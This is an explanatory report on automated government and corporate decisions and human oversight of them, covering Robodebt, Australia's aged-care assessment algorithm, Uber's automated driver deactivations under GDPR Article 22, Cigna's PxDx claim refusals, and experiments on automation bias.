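Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax and benefit records was a reason to investigate. A compliance officer reviewed the file and could require an employer to produce payslips. The new process left most of this work to recipients. Centrelink wrote asking them to confirm or correct their income online, and if they did not supply the details, the computer used averaged income instead. By the end of 2016, Centrelink was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many cases as its staff had previously handled in a year. The debts went back to the 2010–11 tax year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Recipients might therefore need payslips from an employer that had closed years earlier.

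This reversed the burden of proof. The law requires the government to establish that a debt exists, and a missing payslip is not evidence of what someone earned. Centrelink's own files also contained the fortnightly reports that recipients had made at the time, which were better evidence than the yearly total, but Centrelink let an average override them.

The letters made it harder to object. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found in 2017 that the early letters omitted the dedicated helpline's number and did not mention that recipients could ask for more time or for an officer's help. The letters also did little to explain that Centrelink would average recipients' income if they did not respond. Recipients who could not see how Centrelink had calculated the figure had little idea which document would disprove it.

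Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that disability or distress prevented some people from replying at all. Staff could mark a file to show that someone was vulnerable and should be left out of the scheme or get extra help, but these markers often lapsed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that the agency remove any feature that lets them expire automatically. An expired marker is easy to miss because the file then looks like that of someone who never needed one.

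### What the departments already knew

Averaging was technically simple, and the opacity came from the departments that ran the scheme, which had reason to doubt its legality from the start. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with it. The proposal given to ministers in 2015 nevertheless stated that the scheme needed no change in the law. In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz sent the department draft advice that the method was unlawful. The department did not have the advice finalised, and averaging continued for more than a year.

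Leaving legal advice in draft was convenient because nobody had to act on it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommends that departments either finalise such advice within three months or document, in the same period, their decision not to and the reasons for it. It also recommends that officials attach any advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation to the version that ministers see. These rules would have produced a dated record, missing in 2018, of who had chosen to leave the legal question open.

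Some recipients appealed and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt, and similar rulings followed. The tribunal did not publish welfare rulings from its first tier. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, could have appealed to the second tier, which would have made the matter public, but it did not. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the royal commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and kept averaging income.

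As a reviewer, Carney traced the debt to its cause and explained why that cause was unlawful. But an office can lose many such cases and carry on if each ruling changes only one file, and people who had received identical letters had no way to find the ruling that would have helped them. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* notes that the scheme targeted most of its victims after early 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality were already apparent.

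In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that averaged tax data could not establish her debt. In 2020 it decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised.

### Reconstructing the scheme

In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action over Robodebt. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. On top of refunds, the settlement provided A$112 million, including legal costs. Murphy thought it would be hard to prove that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, rather than failed to notice.

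The royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, then obtained far more of the record. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses gave evidence, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The inquiry concluded that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a finding that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day his government received the report. The claimants used the new evidence to reopen their case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million, more than four times the first settlement. The main change between the two settlements was the evidence of what officials knew.

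Tracing the scheme back to individuals took longer. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) finds serious corrupt conduct by two people, one of whom intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. The Commission did not refer either person to prosecutors because it judged that there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence. Criminal courts cannot use key admissions that the two made to its investigators. By Bovens's definition, this is only partial accountability, because the forum that identified and judged the actors did so nine years after the event and without a criminal trial.

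Some of the record also remains closed. The Australian Government accepted, fully or in principle, all 56 of the recommendations it counted, but it declined the royal commission's closing proposal, which would have stopped officials from withholding a document merely because it bears a Cabinet label. This is a large exception because the scheme began as a submission to ministers.

### A tool that assessors may not overrule

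Robodebt removed officials from a decision about money that people had already received. The Integrated Assessment Tool, mandatory in aged care since November 2025, still uses a trained assessor but limits what she can do. She interviews an older person who needs regular help at home, using up to 11 clinical tests, and enters the answers. One algorithm then assigns the person a funding level, and another sets their place in the queue. The eight levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level raises or lowers a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*.

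HelloCare (2025) reported that guidance from May 2025 let assessors adjust the tool's results. *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, includes talking points from five months later for calls to the organisations that employ assessors. Under the policy they describe, assessors who recommend ongoing home support must accept the level that the system generates. The department explained that the new aged-care rules prescribe the criteria for each level and allow no other result. The override button stayed in the software, but only for referrals to residential care and some short-term programs. Assessors who used it had to enter a reason, and the department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with their employers, at first in a "supportive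 and educational" way.

A log of overrides can show where a formula fails, because it records the cases in which a trained person disagreed and why. The department promised to monitor the algorithm's outcomes, but it discouraged assessors from supplying the most useful evidence by treating disagreement as a breach of guidance. An official called an assessment delegate still makes each decision in law, but the delegate has to approve the level that the algorithm produced, so a human name on the decision is very little evidence that a person chose it.

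Families could not easily check the formula either. It has three layers, which deal with what a person can do, how well existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make some cases harder than others. An official wrote in an October 2025 email that experts could scrutinise the algorithm because "it is not a black box model", but acknowledged that the published rules set out only the first two layers and omit the regression equations, the weighted sums that make up the third. The official was right in the technical sense, since anyone who has the equations can follow them, but families who want to know why a relative received level 3 don't have them.

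The department's evidence for the formula was also weaker than its talking points implied. They suggested citing data from more than 22,000 assessments if anyone asked how the department could know the algorithm would be right without clinical judgement. The data came from a 2023 trial, which the consultants Taylor Fry had reviewed for the department. The consultants looked only at whether the data could support a classification system, mainly one that would run alongside funding decisions without determining them. They said an important limitation on their opinion was that a human might keep the final say, and that removing that human was outside the scope of their review.

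### What reviews have shown so far

A person who disagrees with a funding level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. A Senate inquiry heard of 834 such requests between November 2025 and mid-2026, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The Aged Care Guide gives a later total of 989, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the previous system. By early June the department had finalised 606 requests. It had upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. People had withdrawn 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing.

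The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, told a radio interviewer that fewer than half a per cent of 180,000 assessments had led to a request for review, Aged Care Insite reported. Where the department upheld or changed a decision, it changed 59 per cent (132 of 224). These figures are compatible, and neither gives the tool's error rate. People with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review, but many older people who got too little support will not have appealed, especially if they could not tell how the algorithm had scored them. Reviewers also seem to have limited power, because if the rules fix the level of support, they can correct a wrong answer in the assessment but presumably cannot depart from the formula.

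The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened an investigation in April 2026 and published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he said the tool was a "technological black box" without more transparency. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry. One was that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear route to review, and release business rules and algorithms for expert scrutiny. The other was to set up a body to monitor and audit such systems. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

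Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* also quotes him as doubting that the department understands, even now, key parts of the legal framework it created. The department had defended the tool by citing trials and consultations, but these concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. It had also failed to verify that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises reporting by the Guardian. Those qualifications matter more when nobody can correct the tool's output, because assessors can then apply clinical judgement only in the answers they enter.

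Anderson's report is strong evidence about the process but weak evidence about the formula, because he did not test whether the funding levels were clinically right or count how many were wrong. The formula may be better than its critics believe.

### The case for a fixed formula

The government bases its argument on fairness between applicants. Money for aged care is limited, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing designed the 2025 restriction to ensure "consistent and equitable outcomes", so that people with similar needs receive similar support wherever they live and whoever assesses them. If assessors could override freely, a lenient one could give one client thousands of dollars more than another with identical needs, and articulate families would probably get more of these exceptions. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* also lists efficiency and accuracy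 among the usual arguments for automation. Delay is a problem, with about 113,150 people waiting for an aged-care assessment in October 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*.

These are good reasons to use a standard formula, but much weaker reasons to make it unchangeable. Assessors still differ in how they interview people and record the answers, and a fixed formula carries that inconsistency into its results. It also treats two people the same when they differ in ways the questions do not capture. A department could let assessors override the formula, require written reasons and compare override rates between assessors, which would expose any who were lenient. This would not guarantee good corrections, since experiments suggest that reviewers often miss a system's errors, but it would leave a record of where assessors disagreed with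 the formula.

The department let assessors reopen and amend completed assessments. Experts call this a workaround, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. It helps when somebody has entered a wrong answer. But when the answers are right and the result looks wrong, assessors may be tempted to change the answers until the level rises. The record would then make the client look sicker than they are and hide any fault in the formula. Letting assessors openly override the result would at least preserve the original answers.

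### Laws still in preparation

Opposition, Greens and independent senators passed a bill in 2026 to make the tool support professional judgement without replacing it. By July the lower house had not passed it. In October Anderson still found that assessors lacked the authority to substitute their own decision, and he recommended legislation to give them that authority. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* describes a Senate committee's interim report that also called for overrides at the point of assessment. The government has offered a narrower remedy, a review route for exceptional circumstances that it expects to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms, due in the first half of that year.

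The general law has changed more slowly. In 2023 the royal commission called for a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on one (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*), but the framework is still only planned. Of 23 agencies that the Information Commissioner surveyed, only four disclosed their use of automated decisions. Old software can also keep applying rules that Parliament has changed. In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that agencies had wrongly cancelled the payments of more than 1,000 jobseekers because neither their processes nor their computer systems reflected new legislation (Brookes, *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*).

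Another proposal would extend automation to questions that have no formula in the statute. The government's 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations". Its explanatory memorandum defines these to include exercising a discretion or forming a state of mind. The bill had not passed by July. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objects in iTnews that it has too few safeguards against unlawful decisions and would make automated ones harder to review. In the Robodebt case, a tribunal could show that A$500 a fortnight was wrong because the woman had earned nothing. A computer's evaluation of whether some support is reasonable would give a reviewer no such figure to check, so the reviewer would need to know which facts the system used and who decided how much each should count.

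## Uber's automated driver suspensions

Under Australia's aged-care rules, a result that nobody may change is issued in an official's name. In the European Union, that would not be enough to avoid the stricter rules that apply to a decision unless a person had real influence on it. Uber, the American ride-hailing company, has been arguing about this in the Netherlands since 2020, after it cut drivers off from its app for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. In 2023 it lost an appeal because it could not show that its reviewers had influenced its decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber almost €825 million over suspensions that the regulator found had involved no person.

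### When a decision is "solely automated"

The stricter rules are in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. *Profilering en geautomatiseerde besluitvorming, andere rechten van betrokkenen, en transparantie* (Zwenne, 2024) lists refusing a benefit and ending a contract as examples of legal effects, and the automatic rejection of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

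There are three exceptions. A company may decide by software alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law allows it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

Under guidelines that European regulators completed in February 2018, a decision can count as "solely" automated even if a person confirmed it, so a company cannot avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve". According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the guidelines require that human involvement be more than symbolic and that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision.

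The company also has to be able to prove that it followed the GDPR. Zwenne cites an Amsterdam judgment of March 2023 that required Facebook to prove it had properly informed its users, partly because Facebook held most of the relevant facts. That case was about informing users rather than human review, but the reasoning fits Uber's drivers at least as well, because a driver in London cannot find out what a reviewer in another country did with his file.

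### Two opposite rulings in 2021

In October 2020 the British App Drivers & Couriers Union took Uber to court in Amsterdam over drivers it had dismissed. Three of them were from the UK and a fourth was from Lisbon, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber replied that it had deactivated them only after "manual reviews by our specialist team", as quoted in HRreview's *Uber taken to court after firing drivers using automated algorithms*.

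The earliest ruling, in a separate case about six drivers, was a default judgment that the Amsterdam District Court gave on 24 February 2021 because Uber did not appear. According to ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021), the court held that the dismissals rested solely on automated processing and ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers and pay €150,000 in fines and compensation. Uber said it had learned of the case only in April, because the union's lawyers had not followed proper procedure. The judgment is poor evidence of how Uber worked, since nobody had tested the drivers' account.

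In March the same court heard Uber's side in the case of the four drivers, and Uber won. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, Uber said that its software signalled possible fraud, a specialised team investigated under internal protocols, and two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. The court accepted this explanation as proof of meaningful human intervention.

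The court decided two related cases that month, one about Uber drivers' access to their data and one about Ola, a rival platform. It ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court had done so.

### The appeal of April 2023

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on all three cases on 4 April 2023. Lawyers cite the judgments by their European case-law numbers, which are easy to mix up.

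| Judgment | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793 | Four drivers against Uber, over deactivation for suspected fraud | Three drivers won. The court did not accept that Uber's reviewers had made their decisions |
| ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796 | Six drivers against Uber, over access to their data | Uber had to explain how it used automated decisions to set pay and allocate rides |
| ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:804 | Three drivers against Ola, over access to their data | Ola had to explain its fraud probability scores and earnings profiles |

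Summaries of these judgments can be unreliable. WageIndicator's *April 2023* numbers the deactivation case 796 and the data-access case 793. Metikoš's references suggest the reverse, because he cites paragraph 3.25 of judgment 793 for the refusal of one driver's request, and one of the four deactivated drivers lost. WageIndicator also says that all the decisions in the deactivation case involved meaningful human intervention. The District Court found this in 2021, but the appeal court overturned that finding, as confirmed by Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer.

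*Uber judgment*, by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, gives the fullest account of the deactivation case. Uber used a program called ERAF, which looked for many kinds of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of the operational risk team then made the final decision. Uber's protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output before confirming or ruling out fraud.

The effects on the drivers were clearly serious enough for Article 22. Uber had ended their contracts, and they could no longer earn money through the app or recover what they had invested in the work. The judges added that an accusation of fraud could endanger a taxi licence, and that Uber had warned by email that it might go to the police.

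The case therefore depended on what the reviewers did. Uber had said that staff in Krakow investigated each case by hand, but it had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge they had, or how they influenced the result. The court found that Uber had not shown their work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), which quotes the judgment. Worker Info Exchange brought the cases with the union, so it is hardly neutral, but WageIndicator reports the same finding.

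Both courts heard much the same description of Uber's procedure. The District Court accepted it as an account of what had happened, while the appeal court wanted evidence from the drivers' own cases. Cobbe and colleagues' warning about manuals applies here, because a rule requiring two people to agree does not show that either opened the file.

The third driver lost because the court found it plausible enough that a person had really intervened. Uber stated that it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed it. An interview is useful evidence because it gives the reviewer facts that the software lacks and lets the driver point out mistakes. But it doesn't show that the reviewer was willing to change the outcome. A company could appear to comply by having staff read out the accusation, listen to the driver and confirm the deactivation regardless.

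The judgment also does not settle whether any of the four drivers had committed fraud. Worker Info Exchange calls them innocent, but the findings that BDK Advokati reports are about how Uber reached its decisions and what it told the drivers.

### What Uber would have needed to record

The court's criticisms indicate what was missing, but the court did not list required records. The last column below shows what a company would need to have on file before anyone complained, as inferred from those criticisms.

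| What the court looked for | What it found for the three drivers who won | What a company would need to have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Who the reviewers were | Staff at an office in Krakow, with unclear qualifications | Each reviewer's name or role, training, and power to reject the software's finding |
| What they knew | Their level of knowledge was also unclear | Which signals, trips and messages each reviewer opened, and when |
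| How they affected the result | Uber gave no adequate explanation | Each reviewer's own conclusion and reasons, entered before seeing the colleague's |
| Whether they heard the driver | No evidence that Uber had contacted them | The specific accusation, the driver's answer, and what the reviewer made of it, all dated before the final decision |
| Whether conversations ever decided cases | No examples or numbers | How many flagged drivers the team contacted, and how many got their accounts back |

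Most of these entries concern a single driver, but the last concerns the team's whole record. If that entry is missing, it is probably the hardest for a company to reconstruct later, because nobody can remember how a team treated several thousand files. A reviewer can at least tell a court what she remembers of one file, though her memory will be weak evidence years later.

The number of reversals alone also doesn't show how well the team catches wrong flags. Suppose the software flags 1,000 drivers and the team reverses two of the flags. If a separate check of all 1,000 shows that two were wrong, the team may have caught every mistake. If the check shows that 50 were wrong, the team missed at least 48, however much authority it had. A company that wants to rely on its reviewers would therefore have to check a sample of their cases independently.

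A company that proves meaningful review also avoids having to explain the decision under the right to an explanation, because the appeal court read that right as covering only solely automated decisions. The third driver's request for information therefore failed too. Metikoš objects that people also need an explanation when an algorithm plays a crucial part in a decision that a person finally makes. The objection is strong, because a driver cannot easily challenge a reviewer's judgement without knowing what information the software gave the reviewer.

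### The penalty payments

The drivers won on appeal but still did not get the information they had asked for. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had failed to comply with the appeal court's order to explain the decisions about two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. The union says the judge also questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information for the sake of its business.

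*Uber slow on algo transparency* (2023) attributes this dispute more to the automated flags on the drivers' accounts than to the staff reviews that followed. A flag determines whose file reaches a reviewer and what the reviewer looks for. Six months after the appeal, the court still found Uber's explanation of the decisions inadequate, so the drivers had won but could not check why the software had flagged them.

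### The fine of August 2026

The regulator's case began in France, where 171 drivers complained to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which brought their complaints to the French privacy regulator, CNIL, in 2020. The case passed to the Dutch Data Protection Authority because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The Dutch authority decided on 17 August 2026 to fine Uber €824,990,000 and announced the decision four days later. CNA, carrying a Reuters report, and PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* date the conduct to between 2018 and 2022, but The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* gives a starting year of 2020.

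CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the authority objected to Uber's temporary suspensions of drivers for suspected fraud and its temporary or permanent deactivations of drivers with low ratings. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in all of these cases. Fraud signals included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. The authority also found that Uber had not adequately informed drivers about the automated decisions.

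This finding differs from the appeal court's but is compatible with it. The 2023 judgment concerned permanent deactivation for fraud, where Uber had reviewers but could not show that they made a difference. The fine concerns deactivations in which, according to the authority, nobody was involved. The same driver could experience both if software blocked his account on Monday and two people in Krakow confirmed on Thursday that he could not come back. Even an excellent review on Thursday would come too late to prevent the loss of income that began on Monday.

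Zwenne asks his students a related question: whether an algorithm's selection of tax returns for an inspector to check by hand is itself a solely automated decision, or only part of a process that a person completes. The answer is debatable, since the taxpayer may lose nothing until the inspector acts. The question is easier to answer for Uber, because the flag that selected the driver also cut him off.

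If a passenger might be in danger, a platform should probably block the driver at once and investigate afterwards. The case for immediate suspension is weaker for a suspicious detour, because Uber could hold back the disputed part of the fare while someone checks it. It hardly applies to low ratings, because an average rating falls over many trips, which leaves plenty of time for a person to read the file.

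### Uber's defence and the state of the appeal

Uber calls the fine disproportionate and has filed an appeal. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It also denies ever having automated permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings, and this denial contradicts the authority most directly. According to The Next Web, Uber told another outlet that it "no longer" closes accounts permanently through automated systems alone. That suggests it once did, though the wording may be the reporter's.

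Records made at the time could settle much of this. The log of a permanent deactivation should show whether a person acted before the account closed. The start and end times of temporary deactivations would show how long "usually brief" is, and whether some drivers lost a week's income while others lost an hour's.

Uber argues that the fine is disproportionate, saying that it removed 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That is few enough for an investigator to read every file. But the figure does not show how many people the conduct affected, because it covers a single year and excludes drivers Uber suspended over suspected fraud. The authority has not published its own total.

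The fine depends on turnover as well as on the harm. European regulators may fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, which makes the maximum roughly €1.78 billion and this fine about 1.85% of turnover. It is uncertain whether Uber will pay the full amount. It is also contesting the fines of €10 million and €290 million the same authority imposed in 2023 and 2024, and PPC Land cites an analysis that found that close to 40% of the value of announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge.

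### Stricter guidance and a looser proposal

The Dutch authority had been working on a definition of meaningful review before it fined Uber, and it published draft guidance for consultation in March 2025. According to PPC Land, the draft requires that reviewers have real authority to overrule an algorithm and that they use it when a case warrants it. The second requirement is much harder to prove, because a job description can establish that a reviewer had authority, but showing that she used it when she should have requires finding the cases in which the algorithm was wrong.

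Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (March 2026) recommends that platforms publish how much authority their oversight teams have and what training they receive. Uber could not make its reviewers' qualifications clear to a court, so requiring platforms to state them in advance would be a real change. This would also help drivers before they sue, though it would not tell them whether a reviewer had looked at their own case.

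EU law may become more permissive. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may use automated decisions. The text would state that a company may decide by software alone even if a person could have made the decision. PPC Land concludes that the Uber case would have looked different under such a rule. Uber could at least have argued that automatic suspension was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even though its staff could have reviewed the suspensions. That argument would be less useful against the finding that Uber failed to inform drivers, because informing them is a separate duty.

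PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. A Dutch foundation, WIE International, has brought a broader claim. According to Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the foundation argues that Uber breaches Article 22 whenever its software sets a driver's pay for a ride or chooses which driver gets it, and that none of the exceptions applies. The appeal court gave this argument some support in 2023, when it found that Uber's pricing affects drivers considerably because each fare is one of a series of decisions that together determine their income. Better records of human review would not help Uber much, because a person could hardly approve every fare while a passenger waits. Uber would have to show that automated pricing is necessary for its contracts with drivers, or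 that another exception covers it.

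## Whether human reviewers catch a system's errors

Uber could not show a court what its reviewers in Krakow had done with each driver's file. Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, kept monthly figures on its reviewers, which journalists saw. In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payments over two months in 2022. According to Cigna's documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

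### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The company keeps a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses that justify paying for each. When a clinic bills for a listed item, software compares the procedure and diagnosis codes on the claim. Cigna pays automatically if they match. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs off on the refusal. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing off meant "click and submit", and that 50 claims took about ten seconds. Another doctor, Cheryl Dopke, turned down 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

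Cigna seems to have decided most of these refusals when it added a test to the list. In 2014 it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the patient's file. In a presentation, staff estimated that listing the test would lead to 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna listed it. That presentation is better evidence of who decided against those patients than the signature on a refusal letter.

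The doctors' figures came from monthly scorecards that Cigna used to track how many cases each doctor cleared. The scorecards did not make any review more careful, but without them outsiders would have had only letters signed by doctors, which do not show how long a doctor spent on a case.

Cigna (2023) blamed media misrepresentations and described PxDx as a way to speed up payment for a small number of cheap procedures. According to Cigna's fact page on the process, there are about 50 such procedures, Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and refusals make up less than 1% of all its claims. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* reports Cigna's claim that a physician reviews each mismatch individually, in batches of no more than 50. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna's lawyers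 call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and state that doctors looked at the codes, the coverage policy and other basic information. Cigna (2025) also denied in court that PxDx is an "algorithm", although software that sorts claims by comparing codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense.

The 94% figure shows how often the codes match, and is not evidence that Cigna was right to refuse the remaining claims. Cigna's description of the review is more persuasive, because a doctor may well need only a few seconds to confirm that two codes don't match. But a doctor who does only that repeats the software's work, and however long she spent, she could not learn from the codes why the patient had needed the test.

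Nick van Terheyden's claim shows what the codes left out. His doctor suspected that a vitamin D deficiency was causing his bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Dopke signed Cigna's letter refusing to pay. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, a doctor from outside Cigna read his medical record and found the test justified. Few patients get that far, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal a PxDx refusal. In a letter to Cigna reported by ProPublica, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote that insurers reverse about 80% of the refusals that patients appeal. However, her figure concerned requests for approval before treatment, so it is only weak evidence about PxDx refusals.

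Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), rejected the reading that the plans let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On a motion to dismiss, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so he made no finding about what the doctors actually did.

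Cigna's records also helped it in that ruling. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx refusal produces its own letter and that no such letters existed for three of the six plaintiffs. Those three suspected that Cigna often hid its use of the system but had no evidence, so they lost two of their three claims. Patients can hardly find such evidence, because only the insurer knows which claims went through the software. Drozd also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits.

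By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The filing also mentions a parallel suit in Connecticut. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that patients asked a federal court in California on 30 October to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. The court and date fit this case. The dispute over what the doctors did remains unresolved.

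### Following wrong advice

The 1.2-second figure measures the time the doctors spent, but not how many wrong refusals they let through. Researchers can measure missed errors in experiments because they know the right answers and can plant mistakes in a system's advice. They look for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with help from what they were told was an AI system. The system suggested a wrong category for 12 of the 40 images in the main test. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 45%.

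Training may not be enough for people to catch a system's errors either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors written cases to diagnose, with advice from a language model. All had taken 20 hours of training in how to use AI. One group received sound advice on every case, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases. The group given only sound advice averaged about 85% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 73% for the other group. The trial was small and used written cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

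Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found no evidence that people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. In experiments in the Netherlands, they gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some participants believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Those who believed it came from an algorithm did not follow it more often, either in the first study, with 605 participants, or in the second, with 904. A third study, with 1,345 civil servants, also found no automation bias.

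The experiments compared deference to an algorithm with deference to a human expert, so they do not show that officials notice a program's mistakes. People may defer too much to both. In the second study, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They did not find it in the study of civil servants, which took place soon after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits, and they suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert.

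Selective adherence makes reviewers a poor safeguard against discrimination, because those who share a system's prejudice will correct the wrong cases. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this on a larger scale in a study published in 2025. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some participants received advice from an AI programmed to be fair, and others from one programmed to discriminate. Participants followed both kinds of advice equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, but participants' own biases still affected them. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers recommend clearer guidance on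 when to override the AI.

Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a US study of 528 people who screened job applicants. Without AI, or with a neutral AI, participants chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Part of the reason may be that each recommendation can look reasonable on its own, and the discrimination becomes visible only when somebody compares hundreds of them.

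### Conditions that help

Reviewers catch errors in some settings. The best evidence comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a software fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) later worked out what the scores should have been and found that staff had been less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This held even when overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. Unlike the participants in most experiments, the staff were doing their real jobs and did not know anyone would test them.

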